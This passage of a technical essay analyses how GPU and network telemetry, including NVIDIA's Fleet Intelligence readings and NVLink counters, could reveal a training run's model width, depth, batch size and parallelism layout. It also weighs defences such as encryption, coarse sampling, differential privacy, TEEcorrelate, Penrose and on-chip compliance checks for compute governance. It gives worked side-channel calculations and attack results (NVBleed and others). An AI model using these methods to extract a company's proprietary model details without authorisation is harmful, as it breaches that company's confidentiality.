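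The bursts are harder to interpret when communication overlaps with computation. The backward pass handles the last layers first, and most training software starts sending their gradients while the GPU is still working on the earlier layers. This splits the gradient exchange into smaller bursts mixed in with the pipeline messages. Flow records can still separate gradients from pipeline messages because they go to different GPUs, but a network card's byte count can't. In the example, pipeline messages would inflate the estimate by about 6 percent if the 8 tensor partners each sent an eighth of every message, and by about 50 percent if each sent the whole message.

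NCCL can also use a tree instead of a ring, which suits smaller amounts of data. According to *Snoopie* (2026), a communication profiler that displays these patterns, the tree becomes a chain inside a single server. The GPUs in the middle of the chain send twice the size of the data, and those at the ends send it once. Someone who applied the ring formula for 8 GPUs to one of the end GPUs would underestimate the size of the data by 43 percent. With readings from the whole server, they would probably notice the error, because a ring gives every GPU nearly the same traffic.

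### From pipeline messages to width, depth and batch size

A pipeline message contains one width-long list of numbers for each token. For one sequence,

message size = tokens × width × bytes per number

= 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 134 million bytes.

A recipient who knows the sequence length can divide the message size by that length, and by two bytes per value, to get the model's width. If the sequence length is unknown, the same message size fits a width of 4,096 with 16,384 tokens, 8,192 with 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 with 4,096 tokens. The recipient can compare these widths using the parameter count, which it also has. A standard 70-billion-parameter model would need about 348 layers at a width of 4,096, 22 at 16,384, and 87 at 8,192, which is close to the 80 layers of some well-known models of that size.

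The batch size then follows from the total pipeline traffic. In each step, one copy of the model sends 16 messages forward across each stage boundary, totaling 2.15 gigabytes. At 16,384 bytes per token, that is 131,072 tokens per copy, so the batch across all 32 copies is 4.2 million tokens. Unlike the estimate from power readings, this one doesn't require a guess about how fast the GPUs were working. It also doesn't depend on how the company groups its sequences into messages.

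NVLink traffic totals would reveal the model's depth. Each tensor-parallel all-reduce covers the same 134 megabytes, and in a ring of 8 each GPU sends 1.75 times that, or 235 megabytes. The 1,280 all-reduces in a step total about 301 gigabytes per GPU, about 35 times the gradient traffic. Dividing that total by 235 megabytes, 16 sequences and 4 all-reduces per layer gives 20 layers per stage, or 80 across the four stages. The calculation needs only a byte count, so even a slow counter would be enough.

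If the company repeats the forward pass to save memory, each layer needs six all-reduces and the same calculation gives 120 layers. A 120-layer model with a width of 8,192 would have about 97 billion parameters, which contradicts the 70 billion estimated from the gradient traffic, so a careful recipient would see that one of the assumptions was wrong. Each estimate is fragile alone, but they depend on different assumptions, so the recipient can check them against each other.

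The width is even easier to determine during inference. When 8 GPUs generate a single token together, each message they combine holds 8,192 numbers, or 16 kibibytes at 16 bits each. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), a study of linked Apple computers, gives 8 to 16 kibibytes as the typical size of such messages, which would imply widths of 4,096 to 8,192. As with memory traffic, serving several users at once multiplies the message size.

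### All-to-all traffic and experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, different GPUs usually hold different experts. Each expert layer sends every token to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results, which takes two all-to-all exchanges per forward pass. If a model of the same width spread its experts over 8 GPUs, and each GPU started with 8,192 tokens that used two experts each, a GPU would send

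134 MB × 2 experts × 7 ÷ 8 ≈ 235 MB

in the first exchange. (The seven-eighths is there because an eighth of the choices, on average, fall on experts that the GPU holds itself.) Each additional expert per token would add 117 megabytes, so someone who knew the width and the number of tokens could work out how many experts each token uses. Software that sends a token only once to a GPU holding two of its experts would make the number look smaller.

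The total number of experts is harder to infer, because traffic shows which GPU a token went to but not which expert on that GPU handled it. Traffic does show how evenly the company has spread tokens across GPUs. Developers work hard to balance that load, and a rival might find it more useful to know how well the company has done this than how many experts the model has.

All-to-all traffic doesn't prove that a model has experts, because recommendation models and some methods of training on very long texts can also produce it. *TopoOpt* (2022), a design for reconfigurable training networks, tested recommendation-style models with large embedding tables. In one deliberately heavy test, their all-to-all traffic reached 78 percent of the all-reduce traffic. The map of connections may help identify models with experts, since Liu and colleagues show clearly different maps for a dense and a mixture-of-experts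 job on 512 GPUs. They expect their method to handle expert parallelism too but give no results for it.

### Reading NVLink from a neighbouring GPU

Network operators have an ideal view of the traffic between servers. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) examines what an ordinary user can observe when their GPU shares NVLink connections with someone else's. A spy program repeatedly copied small blocks of data across the link and timed the copies, which took longer when the other user was sending data. It also read NVLink performance counters, some of which included everyone's traffic on a shared link.

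Researchers ran 8 molecular simulations and trained 10 small neural networks, recording each of the 18 applications 50 times. On two V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, their best classifier used both timing and counters to identify the application with an F1 score of 97.8 percent. Timing alone gave 96.8 percent, so blocking the counters would barely have lowered the score. With eight GPUs on the same cloud, the best score fell to 85 percent.

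This attack, too, can only identify programs from a known list. Zhang and colleagues tested it on old image classifiers and simpler networks, using only the first two generations of NVLink, and left the recovery of layer settings to future work. I wouldn't rely much on the 97.8 percent figure to judge what someone could learn about a large language model.

Two of their other findings matter more for telemetry. When they cut the sampling rate to once a second in a related test, the attack could still identify which of 50 cartoon characters a GPU was rendering, with an F1 score above 40 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Slow NVLink readings reveal less than fast ones, but they can still reveal a good deal. They also found that the counters can report each link separately. On servers like theirs, where each link connects two GPUs directly, this would show which GPU another was communicating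 with. Newer servers route NVLink through switches, so the link wouldn't identify the other GPU.

In another experiment, the spy and the target were in separate virtual machines, with an unused NVLink connection between their GPUs. The counters on the spy's side still followed the target's activity closely enough for the spy to identify the characters with an F1 score of 88.6 percent. NVIDIA's block on the counters doesn't prevent this, because the large cloud providers let customers install older drivers that lack the block.

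### What encrypting the links would hide

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to keep a customer's data from the machine's operator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the multi-GPU version for the older Hopper chips encrypts traffic between processor and GPU but not between GPUs. Blackwell chips also encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs, in groups of up to eight. NVIDIA claims that inference in this mode runs at up to 98 percent of normal speed. The 70-billion-parameter run occupies 128 eight-GPU servers, so its gradients and pipeline messages would still leave the protected groups, and the company would have to encrypt them separately on the network.

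Encryption is worth using because it hides the numbers in the messages. Gradients are especially sensitive, and *FLARE* (2025) recounts how researchers have reconstructed training examples from them. But as with encrypted memory traffic, the sender, receiver, size and time of each message stay visible, in this case to whoever runs the network. Every calculation above uses only that information.

*FLARE* demonstrates this on a much smaller scale. An attacker captures encrypted Wi-Fi traffic while devices jointly train a model, and infers the type of neural network from the sizes and timing of the packets. *FLINT* (2026) tried something similar on 5G, where the observer could see only the radio signal's properties and not individual packets, but found that coarse traffic statistics weren't enough to distinguish modern model families. An operator's flow records are much closer to the Wi-Fi case.

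Confidential mode does more to limit telemetry by switching off the GPU's performance counters, though Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a separate developer mode that turns them back on. This protection for the customer conflicts with any governance scheme that relies on those counters, because a regulator would have to ask NVIDIA to weaken the mode or do without the readings. The operator's own network cards and switches still count bytes when confidential mode is on.

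To hide the volumes, a company would have to send dummy data. A 400-gigabit network card can send 200 gigabytes in a four-second step, but the gradients take up only 8.5 gigabytes. Keeping every card constantly busy would hide the rhythm and the totals, but more than nine-tenths of the traffic would be dummy data, and other customers would have to share the network with it. A lower constant rate would need less dummy data but would make the GPUs wait for their gradients. The company could instead round every message up to a standard size, which would add much less dummy data and make the width and parameter count harder to estimate. This would not hide the layout, because the same GPUs would still exchange data at the same times.

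## What Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software collects

Many of the readings covered so far already leave customers' data centres through Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) made it generally available in May, and by the end of November it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA presents the service as a way for operators to find faulty or idle machines, though it will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use it against smuggling, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators.)

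### From the server to NVIDIA's cloud

The operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* traces the readings from the GPU through its driver, NVML and DCGM to the agent. The agent checks the health of each component and makes the results available to the operator's own monitoring tools. If the operator has enrolled the machine, the agent also sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Operators log in there to see a dashboard of the whole fleet, with charts for individual machines.

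Firmware checks use a separate process. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. NVIDIA's attestation service compares these measurements with reference values generated when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. According to NVIDIA, these checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the monitoring also covers older ones.

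NVIDIA does not describe a comparable signature for the usage readings, so an operator could still alter them before they reach NVIDIA. Customers can request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, but the signature only confirms what the service received.

NVIDIA says that the agent is read-only and doesn't change a server's configuration. In its first announcement of the service, NVIDIA also said that the software cannot modify GPUs or their operations, and that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Customers can check the claims about the agent by reading its source code. *Configuration*, NVIDIA's guide to the agent's settings, does list a fault-injection feature for testing, which is off by default. The agent's code can't show whether the chips have a kill switch, which depends on their hardware and firmware, or what NVIDIA does with the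 data.

### What the agent sends

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields, with a reason for each. They include:

- utilization of the GPU and its memory, and the amount of memory in use
- the share of time the tensor cores were active, with separate figures for integer, half-precision and double-precision work
- activity of the ordinary 16-, 32- and 64-bit units, and of the memory interface
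- bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe
- power, temperature, clock speeds, and total energy used since the driver last loaded
- memory errors, NVLink errors and recoveries, and XID errors, which are NVIDIA's codes for serious GPU faults
- serial numbers, unique identifiers, and firmware, driver and operating-system versions
- the server's name, its hardware network addresses, and its private and public IP addresses

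NVIDIA's reasons mostly concern maintenance, but some concern the workload. The company recommends the integer tensor reading for tuning quantized inference, in which a model runs on low-precision numbers, so it evidently expects operators to learn something about a workload's numeric precision from that reading.

None of the fields records kernel names or memory addresses. The agent's online overview (NVIDIA, 2026) also lists monitoring for networks and InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. The overview doesn't specify whether this includes the number of bytes each network card sends.

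### Timing, storage and access

The operator can change how often the agent takes readings and how long they are kept.

| Data | Default | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and health checks | Once a minute | Once a second to once a day |
| Export to NVIDIA | Once a minute | Once a second to once a day |
| Hardware and software inventory | Once an hour | Every five minutes or slower, or off |
| Attestation | Once a day | Every five minutes or slower, or off |
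| Storage on the server | 24 hours | One minute or more |
| Storage by NVIDIA | 365 days | Customer sets the period |

NVIDIA doesn't say in its configuration guide whether a once-a-minute activity reading averages the whole minute or captures a single moment. NVIDIA's *Settings* gives the 365-day default but not the shortest or longest period a customer can choose.

Operators can turn off four classes of data: metrics, events, machine information and health checks. They can also turn off individual components of the agent, and NVIDIA's sample configuration turns off the one for DCGM's profiling counters. That should remove the tensor-core and memory-activity readings, but some NVLink traffic data might still be exported because NVIDIA lists another NVLink bandwidth field outside the profiling group. An operator can stop all exports by unenrolling the machine with a single command, as NVIDIA's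 *Usage* explains.

Whoever administers the server sets these controls. NVIDIA offers the service to cloud tenants as well as owners and operators, so a tenant that controls its machines could install the agent and choose the settings. But if the cloud company manages the server's software, it could enrol the machine and send readings of the tenant's work to NVIDIA. The tenant would have to rely on its contract to prevent this.

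Customers access the software through their accounts on NGC, NVIDIA's cloud portal. NVIDIA's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes how they can share their data with their cloud provider to get help with faults. According to the release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*, cloud providers can set their own alerts on tenants' machines and see an analysis of each burst of XID errors, including whether it disrupted a job. A provider could learn from this analysis when a training run had failed.

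NVIDIA's guides describe access for customers and cloud providers in some detail, but they don't explain which NVIDIA employees can see a customer's readings or when the company would give those readings to a government. NVIDIA also says it will gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its customers to help predict failures. It doesn't specify which signals these are or how it makes them anonymous, and it's unclear whether a customer's retention setting applies to them.

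### What the readings could reveal

The table compares the fields with the information a customer might want to keep secret. "Possible" means that calculations under reasonable assumptions support the inference, but nobody has demonstrated it with comparable readings.

| Secret | Relevant fields | Once a minute | Once a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the job is training | Power, utilization, memory in use | Possible | Shown by experiment |
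| Architecture: which known model is running | Power, temperature, utilization, memory in use | Possible with hours of readings | Possible; experiments used at least seven readings a second |
| Architecture: width | Tensor activity, NVLink bytes | Possible | Possible |
| Model size | Memory in use | Possible, but only an upper limit | Possible, but only an upper limit |
| Parallelism layout | Memory in use | Possible | Possible |
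| Numeric precision | Tensor activity by format | Possible | Possible |
| Custom kernels | None directly | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Batch size | Power, tensor activity | Out of reach from one server | Possible if steps take over two seconds |
| Start, stalls and end of a run | Utilization, errors | Possible to within about a minute | Possible to within seconds |

The default rate is one reading a minute, sixty times slower than the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized training. That is too slow for a single server's log to show the repeating pattern of four-second training steps. Even so, a recipient of the data who saw 1,024 GPUs running steadily for a month would probably guess that they were training a model.

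Slow sampling does much less to hide totals. In the earlier estimate of batch size from power readings, the recipient had to guess how fast each GPU was working, but Fleet Intelligence largely removes the need to guess. If a chip can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its tensor cores are active 40 percent of the time, it does roughly 400 trillion per second. Over 30 days, 1,024 such GPUs would do about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, around 1 percent of the old US reporting threshold. The earlier estimate of the total amount of training text would also involve much less guesswork.

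Combining each GPU's speed with its NVLink traffic would reveal the model's width. With 8 tensor partners and 16-bit numbers, each GPU sends 14 × width bytes per token for each layer. This comes from four all-reduces, each sending 1.75 times the data, at two bytes per number. The GPU also does an eighth of the layer's arithmetic, or 6 × 12 × width² ÷ 8 = 9 × width² operations. In the example run, each GPU would send about 70 gigabytes a second over NVLink, so

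width = (14 ÷ 9) × operations per second ÷ NVLink bytes per second

= (14 ÷ 9) × (400 × 10¹²) ÷ (70 × 10⁹) ≈ 8,900.

The true width is 8,192. The recipient doesn't need the step time, the batch size or the number of layers, and hourly averages would work as well as more frequent readings. If the company repeated the forward pass to save memory, both the arithmetic and the traffic would rise, and the estimate would fall only to about 7,900. But some newer servers add up the partial results inside the NVLink switch, which reduces traffic and would make the model look wider than it is.

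Memory readings could also reveal the parallelism layout. The vocabulary table adds 131 million parameters to every GPU in the first pipeline stage, or about 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and the agent reports memory in megabytes, which is precise enough to show the difference. If 256 of the 1,024 GPUs used noticeably more memory than the rest, the recipient could guess that there were four stages of 256 GPUs. With 8 tensor-parallel GPUs per server, that would mean 32 copies of the model. This inference would fail if the training software reserved the same amount of memory on every GPU, and a similar table in the last stage could mislead the recipient.

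The agent's readings clearly show the numerical precision of only some workloads. It has separate tensor readings for integer and half-precision work, but NVIDIA's descriptions of them don't mention 8-bit floating-point numbers. A recipient of the data would have to know which reading includes that format, as NVIDIA's engineers presumably do.

Batch size may also be easier to infer than the table suggests. If each of the run's 128 servers reported at a different moment in the minute, their combined logs would contain about two readings a second, enough to detect a four-second rhythm under the same conditions as before.

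### Proving a chip's identity and location

A regulator checking for smuggling needs much less data than the software collects. The service can identify a chip from its signed attestation and a record that links the certificate to a serial number. Daily attestation produces 365 results per GPU each year. Usage readings, which don't help identify the chip, produce 525,600 values per field for each GPU over the same period if taken once a minute.

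Location is harder to prove. The agent reports the server's public IP address, but the operator can route the agent's messages through a proxy elsewhere. The dashboard also groups machines into compute zones. An older guide, NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, describes these zones as corresponding to places such as data centres or countries. However, the zone is only a label the operator supplies. Machines without one appear as "Unassigned", according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*.

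TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, before the launch, an NVIDIA official described a stronger method, in which the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The agent's documented settings include no such method. The service measures delays in the arrival of machine data, but NVIDIA presents this as a way to monitor the service's own performance. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify location during audits.

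A delay test would also need precise timing. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so every millisecond of unexplained delay in a round trip adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. If attestation time varied unpredictably by a tenth of a second, the distance would be uncertain by 10,000 kilometres, too much to tell Malaysia from China. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs writes that the data can pinpoint each GPU's location, a stronger claim than NVIDIA's documentation supports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

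An operator can already send proof of identity without most of the workload readings. Since version 1.3, the agent has sent hardware inventory separately from telemetry, and an operator can keep inventory and attestation on while turning off metrics, events and health checks. Turning off metrics may have a side effect, because newer versions of the service use one of them to tell whether the agent is running. It is even less clear whether NVIDIA would accept such a limited feed from neoclouds that it requires to enrol.

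## Coarser readings, binning and added noise

Operators who run Fleet Intelligence can reduce its readings to one a day, which is the simplest way to make telemetry reveal less. A chip maker or cloud company could also round the readings, pool them across many chips or add random noise. These methods hide brief events and small differences fairly well, but they are much worse at hiding a model's size or the total amount of training, because those affect every reading in the run.

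### From one reading a second to one an hour

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter run lasts 90 days. Each GPU produces about 7.8 million readings of each field at one reading a second, or 2,160 at one an hour. Each hourly reading covers 900 four-second training steps, so the recipient can no longer see the rhythm of the steps or use it to estimate the batch size.

Totals survive because an hour's average is simply the average of its 3,600 one-second averages. If the tensor readings imply that each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, then

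total operations = GPUs × operations per second × seconds

= 1,024 × (400 × 10¹²) × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴

at either rate. At 420 billion operations per token, the company trained on about 7.6 trillion tokens.

| What the recipient wants to know | One reading a second | One reading an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Step time, and the batch size that follows from it | Possible | Lost |
| Total operations and amount of training text | Possible | Unchanged |
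| Width, from tensor activity and NVLink bytes | About 8,900 | Unchanged |
| Mix of number formats | Possible on some chips | Unchanged |
| Upper limit on model size, from memory in use | Possible | Unchanged |
| A ten-second stall | Visible | Lost: activity averages 39.9 percent instead of 40 |
| A five-minute stall | Visible, with its exact time | Visible as one low reading, 36.7 percent instead of 40 |

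Hourly averages don't hide a run's start time very well. If a GPU's activity averages 20 percent in the first hour and 40 percent in each later hour, the job probably started about halfway through the first hour.

A chip could take one instantaneous reading an hour instead of recording an hourly average. The recipient would then have to estimate the totals. With 2,160 readings, the estimated average would typically be off by only about 0.65 percentage points, even if activity had a standard deviation of 30 points.

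Hourly readings would suit a regulator that enforces a training threshold, since it needs only the total. They would be less useful for telling training from inference, which Rahman and Tajdari did with windows as short as five seconds. A customer might reasonably object that the slower rate removes some of the information the regulator wanted but still exposes the model's width.

Withholding a field would do more to hide the width. The calculation needs both tensor activity and NVLink traffic, so leaving out the NVLink bytes would prevent it at any sampling rate. In *ProxyVM*, Ren, Ahmed and colleagues tested how much information each extra field can add, using small image networks on an Intel processor. With two counters, a classifier was 72 percent accurate at telling whether a network's filters moved one step or three steps at a time. Adding a third counter, the number of instructions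 per batch, raised the accuracy to 98 percent.

With the same three counters, the classifier was only 53 percent accurate on the number of layers and 54 percent on the batch size. Ren and colleagues think this is because several settings change the instruction count in similar ways. They describe this ambiguity as a form of deniability, because different networks can produce nearly the same readings. The ambiguity shrank as they added counters. It may be smaller for a large language model, because the earlier calculations separated width from depth.

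### Rounding and pooling

Rounding puts readings into bins. If the chip reports tensor activity to the nearest 10 percentage points, a reading of 40 percent could mean anything from 35 to 45 percent. The total for the run would then lie between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the width estimate between about 7,800 and 10,000. Developers tend to choose round numbers, so 8,192 would still be an obvious guess.

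Rounding errors also tend to cancel when activity moves up and down by more than the width of a bin, because some readings round up and others round down. The average of the rounded readings is then close to the true average.

Small, steady differences are easier to hide. GPUs in the first pipeline stage used about 2.1 gigabytes more memory than the rest, which could reveal the number of stages. With bins 10 gigabytes wide, the two groups would fall into the same bin about four times in five. The rest of the time, a bin edge would lie between them, and the recipient would see a 10-gigabyte difference.

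Pooling the readings of all 1,024 GPUs would hide this difference and most other signs of the parallelism layout. But the GPUs all do nearly the same work, so the recipient could still divide the pooled figures by 1,024 and repeat the calculations for width and training text.

Pooling readings over many customers protects more. In a cloud with 100,000 equally busy GPUs, the run would make up about 1 percent of the total. But a recipient that compared the totals before and after the run ended would see them fall by about 1 percent, and could attribute the drop to this customer if other customers' use had been steady. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to add enough noise to hide a change of that size.

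### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy puts a limit on what anyone can learn from a noisy result about one protected unit, such as a person in a medical database. As Lou, Chen and colleagues, in *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, define it, a randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if

P(A(x) ∈ Z) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x′) ∈ Z)

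for every set of results Z and every pair of datasets x and x′ that differ in one protected unit. The number ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the unit's real data as with any other data in its place. The recipient therefore learns very little about that unit.

The usual way to achieve this for a single number is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise with an average size of

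noise = Δ ÷ ε.

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one protected unit could change the true answer. Small noise is more likely than large noise, and positive and negative noise are equally likely.

Suppose a GPU adds Laplace noise to its tensor activity reading every second, with a privacy loss of 0.1 per reading, and the protected unit is the whole run. Activity ranges from 0 to 100 percent, so Δ is 100 points and the noise averages 1,000 points in size. A true reading of 40 might be reported as −700 or 1,300, so a single reading appears to reveal very little.

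But all the readings describe the same run. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for repeated releases, their privacy losses add up:

7,776,000 readings × 0.1 ≈ 780,000.

The definition now allows a result to be up to e^780,000 times as likely under one version of the run as under another, which is no protection. Advanced composition, a tighter rule, lowers the loss to about 83,000 if the company accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails, but a loss that large is just as useless.

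The recipient could also average the readings. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the average would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true average after a day, and within half a point after 90 days. To keep the total privacy loss at 1 with basic composition, even for only one field on one GPU, the GPU would have to add noise with an average size of 780 million percentage points to each reading.

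Noise has worked against an observer with much less data. Lou and colleagues studied programs that AMD's hardware encryption shields from the machine's operator. The operator could still read four performance counters a thousand times a second, and used them to recover the sequence of layers in 30 common neural networks with 90.5 percent accuracy. The researchers had the customer's own software run extra instructions as noise, using differential privacy to set the amount. The noise reduced the accuracy of this and two other attacks from about 90 percent to 2 percent and slowed programs by about 3 percent.

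The other two attacks, which identified websites and counted keystrokes, used three-second recordings. A 90-day log is 2.6 million times as long, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with telemetry.

### Choosing what to protect

The company uses much less of its privacy budget if it releases a single total, because it then incurs the privacy loss only once. A signed yes or no would reveal even less. Suppose a cloud company with 100,000 GPUs announces the total number of operations they did in 90 days, with a privacy loss of 1. Each GPU can do at most 1,000 trillion operations per second and averages 400 trillion. The amount of noise needed depends on what counts as one protected unit.

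| Protected unit | Average noise, in operations | Share of the 100,000-GPU total | Share of the total if the cluster has only 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job on 8 GPUs for one day | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| The 70-billion-parameter run | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.6% | 250% |
| A customer with ten such runs | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 26% | Too large for the cluster |

If small jobs are the protected units, the published total is almost exact, but the 90-day run may be less protected. If it crashed and restarted 50 times and the company counted each restart as a new job, a privacy loss of 0.1 per job would add up to 5 for the run. Some results could then be 148 times as likely under one version of the run as under another.

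Protecting each customer avoids that problem, but one customer may use the whole cluster. The noise then has to be large enough to hide whether the cluster was busy, and noise equal to 250 percent of the true total would make the reported figure worthless. A developer might prefer to protect all the work on each model, which could include a long training run, several shorter ones and a year of inference. The hardware has no obvious way to identify which jobs belong to the same model.

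Differential privacy makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether one company's run crossed a threshold, because it is designed to hide facts about any single protected unit. Noisy totals would be more useful for statistics, such as how much of a country's computing power goes into AI.

### TEEcorrelate and errors with a fixed limit

Another approach limits the error directly, so that the readings stay useful. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence of this kind for trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated regions whose contents a machine's operator cannot read. AMD lets the operator read the performance counters while a customer's protected software is running, and researchers have used the readings to steal cryptographic keys. Intel hides the protected software's activity from the operator, who then can't use the counters to balance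 loads or spot malicious programs.

TEEcorrelate would give the operator approximate readings. It updates the counters only about once every million completed instructions, so the operator can't tell which instruction caused an event. It then adds a random error to each counter. At the recommended setting, the error never exceeds 1,024 counts in either direction, and it doesn't build up over time because it applies to the running total.

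Weissteiner and colleagues calculated how much this would slow down known attacks:

- recovering an RSA encryption key would take 824.6 days instead of about 7 minutes
- guessing a six-digit one-time password would take 34.7 days instead of 18 seconds, by which time the password would have expired
- recovering the secret that generates such passwords would take 285.4 days instead of 0.58 seconds

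They assume an attacker who knows everything except the secret, so real attacks would probably take longer. They estimate that entering and leaving the protected environment would take less than 0.1 percent longer. All of this applies to a hypothetical version of AMD's hardware.

The attacks slow down so much because one bit of a key may change a counter by only one event. To detect that change through the noise, an attacker would have to repeat the measurement about 166,000 times, and would still be wrong 19 percent of the time.

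A model's dimensions affect the counters far more. In the 70-billion-parameter run, each GPU reads a block of 8,192 by 1,024 weights for one attention matrix. If the company had made the model slightly narrower, with a width of 8,064, the block would be about 520,000 bytes smaller, and a counter that measures memory traffic in 32-byte pieces would read 16,000 lower. That difference, from a single read of one matrix, is nearly 16 times the largest error TEEcorrelate allows.

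Weissteiner and colleagues acknowledge that their design may offer no protection when a secret changes a counter by thousands of counts. Raising the limit on the error wouldn't help for long, because any fixed limit becomes negligible as the total grows during a run. An error that grew with the total could hide the model's dimensions, but it would have to be about a quarter of the reading to make 80 layers look like 60. An error that large would make it hard for the operator to use the counters for anything.

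For an AI company, TEEcorrelate would be more useful for protecting cryptographic keys on the processors that run alongside its GPUs. Nobody has shown that it would work on a GPU.

### Penrose and pooled histograms

*Penrose*, a design from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and NVIDIA, relies on pooling and encryption instead of noise. Its purpose is to show chip designers how customers use their GPUs without showing them what any one customer is running. A reading passes through five steps:

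1. Software on each GPU measures about one kernel in 10,000, which slows programs by 0.045 percent on average.
2. It sorts the readings into a histogram with 128 bins and discards the individual values.
3. It encrypts the count in each bin and sends the histogram over Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address.
4. An aggregation server adds together histograms from the same program. The encryption allows addition, so the server never sees the counts. It recognizes programs by a hash of their sequence of kernels.
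5. The chip designer, who holds the only key, decrypts the sums.

In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs and 2,000 programs, the method covered more than 99 percent of the programs' kernels within about a day. In tests on 32 real GPUs, the sampled histograms differed from complete ones by an average of 1.12 percent. The designers considered differential privacy but rejected it because, in their experiments, the noise spoiled the fine detail they wanted to measure. That seems a reasonable choice for improving chips, but it leaves customers without a mathematical limit on what the sums reveal.

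The histograms still contain a lot of information. When the designers ran Llama-3-405B, a large open-weight language model, the tensor cores were active about 60 percent of the time while it processed prompts and about 6 percent while it generated text. The average, 14.7 percent, would have made the GPU look lightly used, but the histogram showed both phases clearly. It did hide their timing, because three bursts of prompt processing, lasting 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, appeared only as 15.2 percent of the active time.

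Across the eight models the designers tested, peak tensor activity during prompt processing ranged from 11 to 64 percent. Pooling all the models into one histogram hid these differences, so the designers recommend a separate histogram for each model. Chip designers need that detail, but it could also help someone identify a model.

Penrose depends on each program having many users. If a company trains an unreleased model with its own kernels, it may be the only user of that program, and the pooled histogram would contain only that company's readings. Requiring a minimum number of contributing GPUs wouldn't solve this, because 1,024 of them could belong to one company. The server couldn't count companies instead, because Penrose is designed to hide who sent each histogram.

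The protection also fails if the two recipients cooperate. The chip designer's key can decrypt individual histograms, so they stay private only if the aggregation server doesn't pass them on. The scheme's designers assume that the two don't collude, but a government with authority over both could order them to.

### Can pooling serve a regulator?

A regulator can't use Penrose in its current form to determine whether a particular operator has broken a rule, because it removes the link between a reading and its source. It also assumes that participants report honestly, which a regulator couldn't rely on. Its designers suggest that GPUs could sign their readings, possibly with a form of attestation that proves a chip is genuine without identifying it. That would stop an operator from inventing readings, but the regulator still wouldn't know which operator each one came from.

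A regulator could instead have each operator pool readings over its own fleet. The encryption would then hide individual GPUs' readings from the regulator, which would see only the total computing done by the operator's chips. This could work quite well for a cloud company with thousands of small customers, since the regulator would learn very little about any one customer.

Pooling would work badly for the largest customers, whom a training threshold is meant to catch. If the 70-billion-parameter run uses a whole data centre, the operator's total is the customer's total. In a mixed fleet, a total above the threshold wouldn't show whether one run had crossed it or a hundred smaller runs had together. The regulator would need a separate total for each large run, which would remove most of the benefit of pooling.

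### Synthetic stand-ins

A customer could share an artificial program that behaves like its real workload instead of sharing readings of that workload. Ren and colleagues propose software that would profile a workload on the customer's premises and produce such a program for hardware vendors. The software would replace sensitive data with synthetic data and could also replace operations with others that have similar memory behaviour, such as using sorting in place of table lookups. Their published results were preliminary.

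A stand-in program has to resemble the original to be useful. *Beyond Guess and Check* (Chen, Garcia de Gonzalo and colleagues, 2025) describes stand-ins as a more private alternative to the full application, as long as they capture its characteristics accurately. For a language model, those characteristics include the sizes of its matrix multiplications. A stand-in that moved the same number of bytes and did the same arithmetic would reveal the model's width and depth. To hide these, the customer would have to change the dimensions and accept a less accurate stand-in.

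Companies also disguise real records before sharing them. *Obfuscatory obscurantism*, a Google paper from 2012, describes how the company altered traces of its production workloads so that outside researchers could use them without learning trade secrets or personal information. Google chose what to hide and which questions researchers could still answer with the data.

A stand-in is acceptable for research, where a company has little reason to mislead. But a regulator checking compliance needs evidence of what the chips did, because a customer that had broken the rules could build its stand-in from a workload that complied.

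## Checking compliance on the chip and exporting only a verdict

A regulator that enforces a training threshold needs to know only whether a run has crossed it. The chips could check this themselves and export a verdict, a short signed statement of whether the workload met the rule, while the underlying readings stay inside the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for this called flexHEG. The aim is to let rival states verify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without learning the exact amount or other technical details.

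### The flexHEG design

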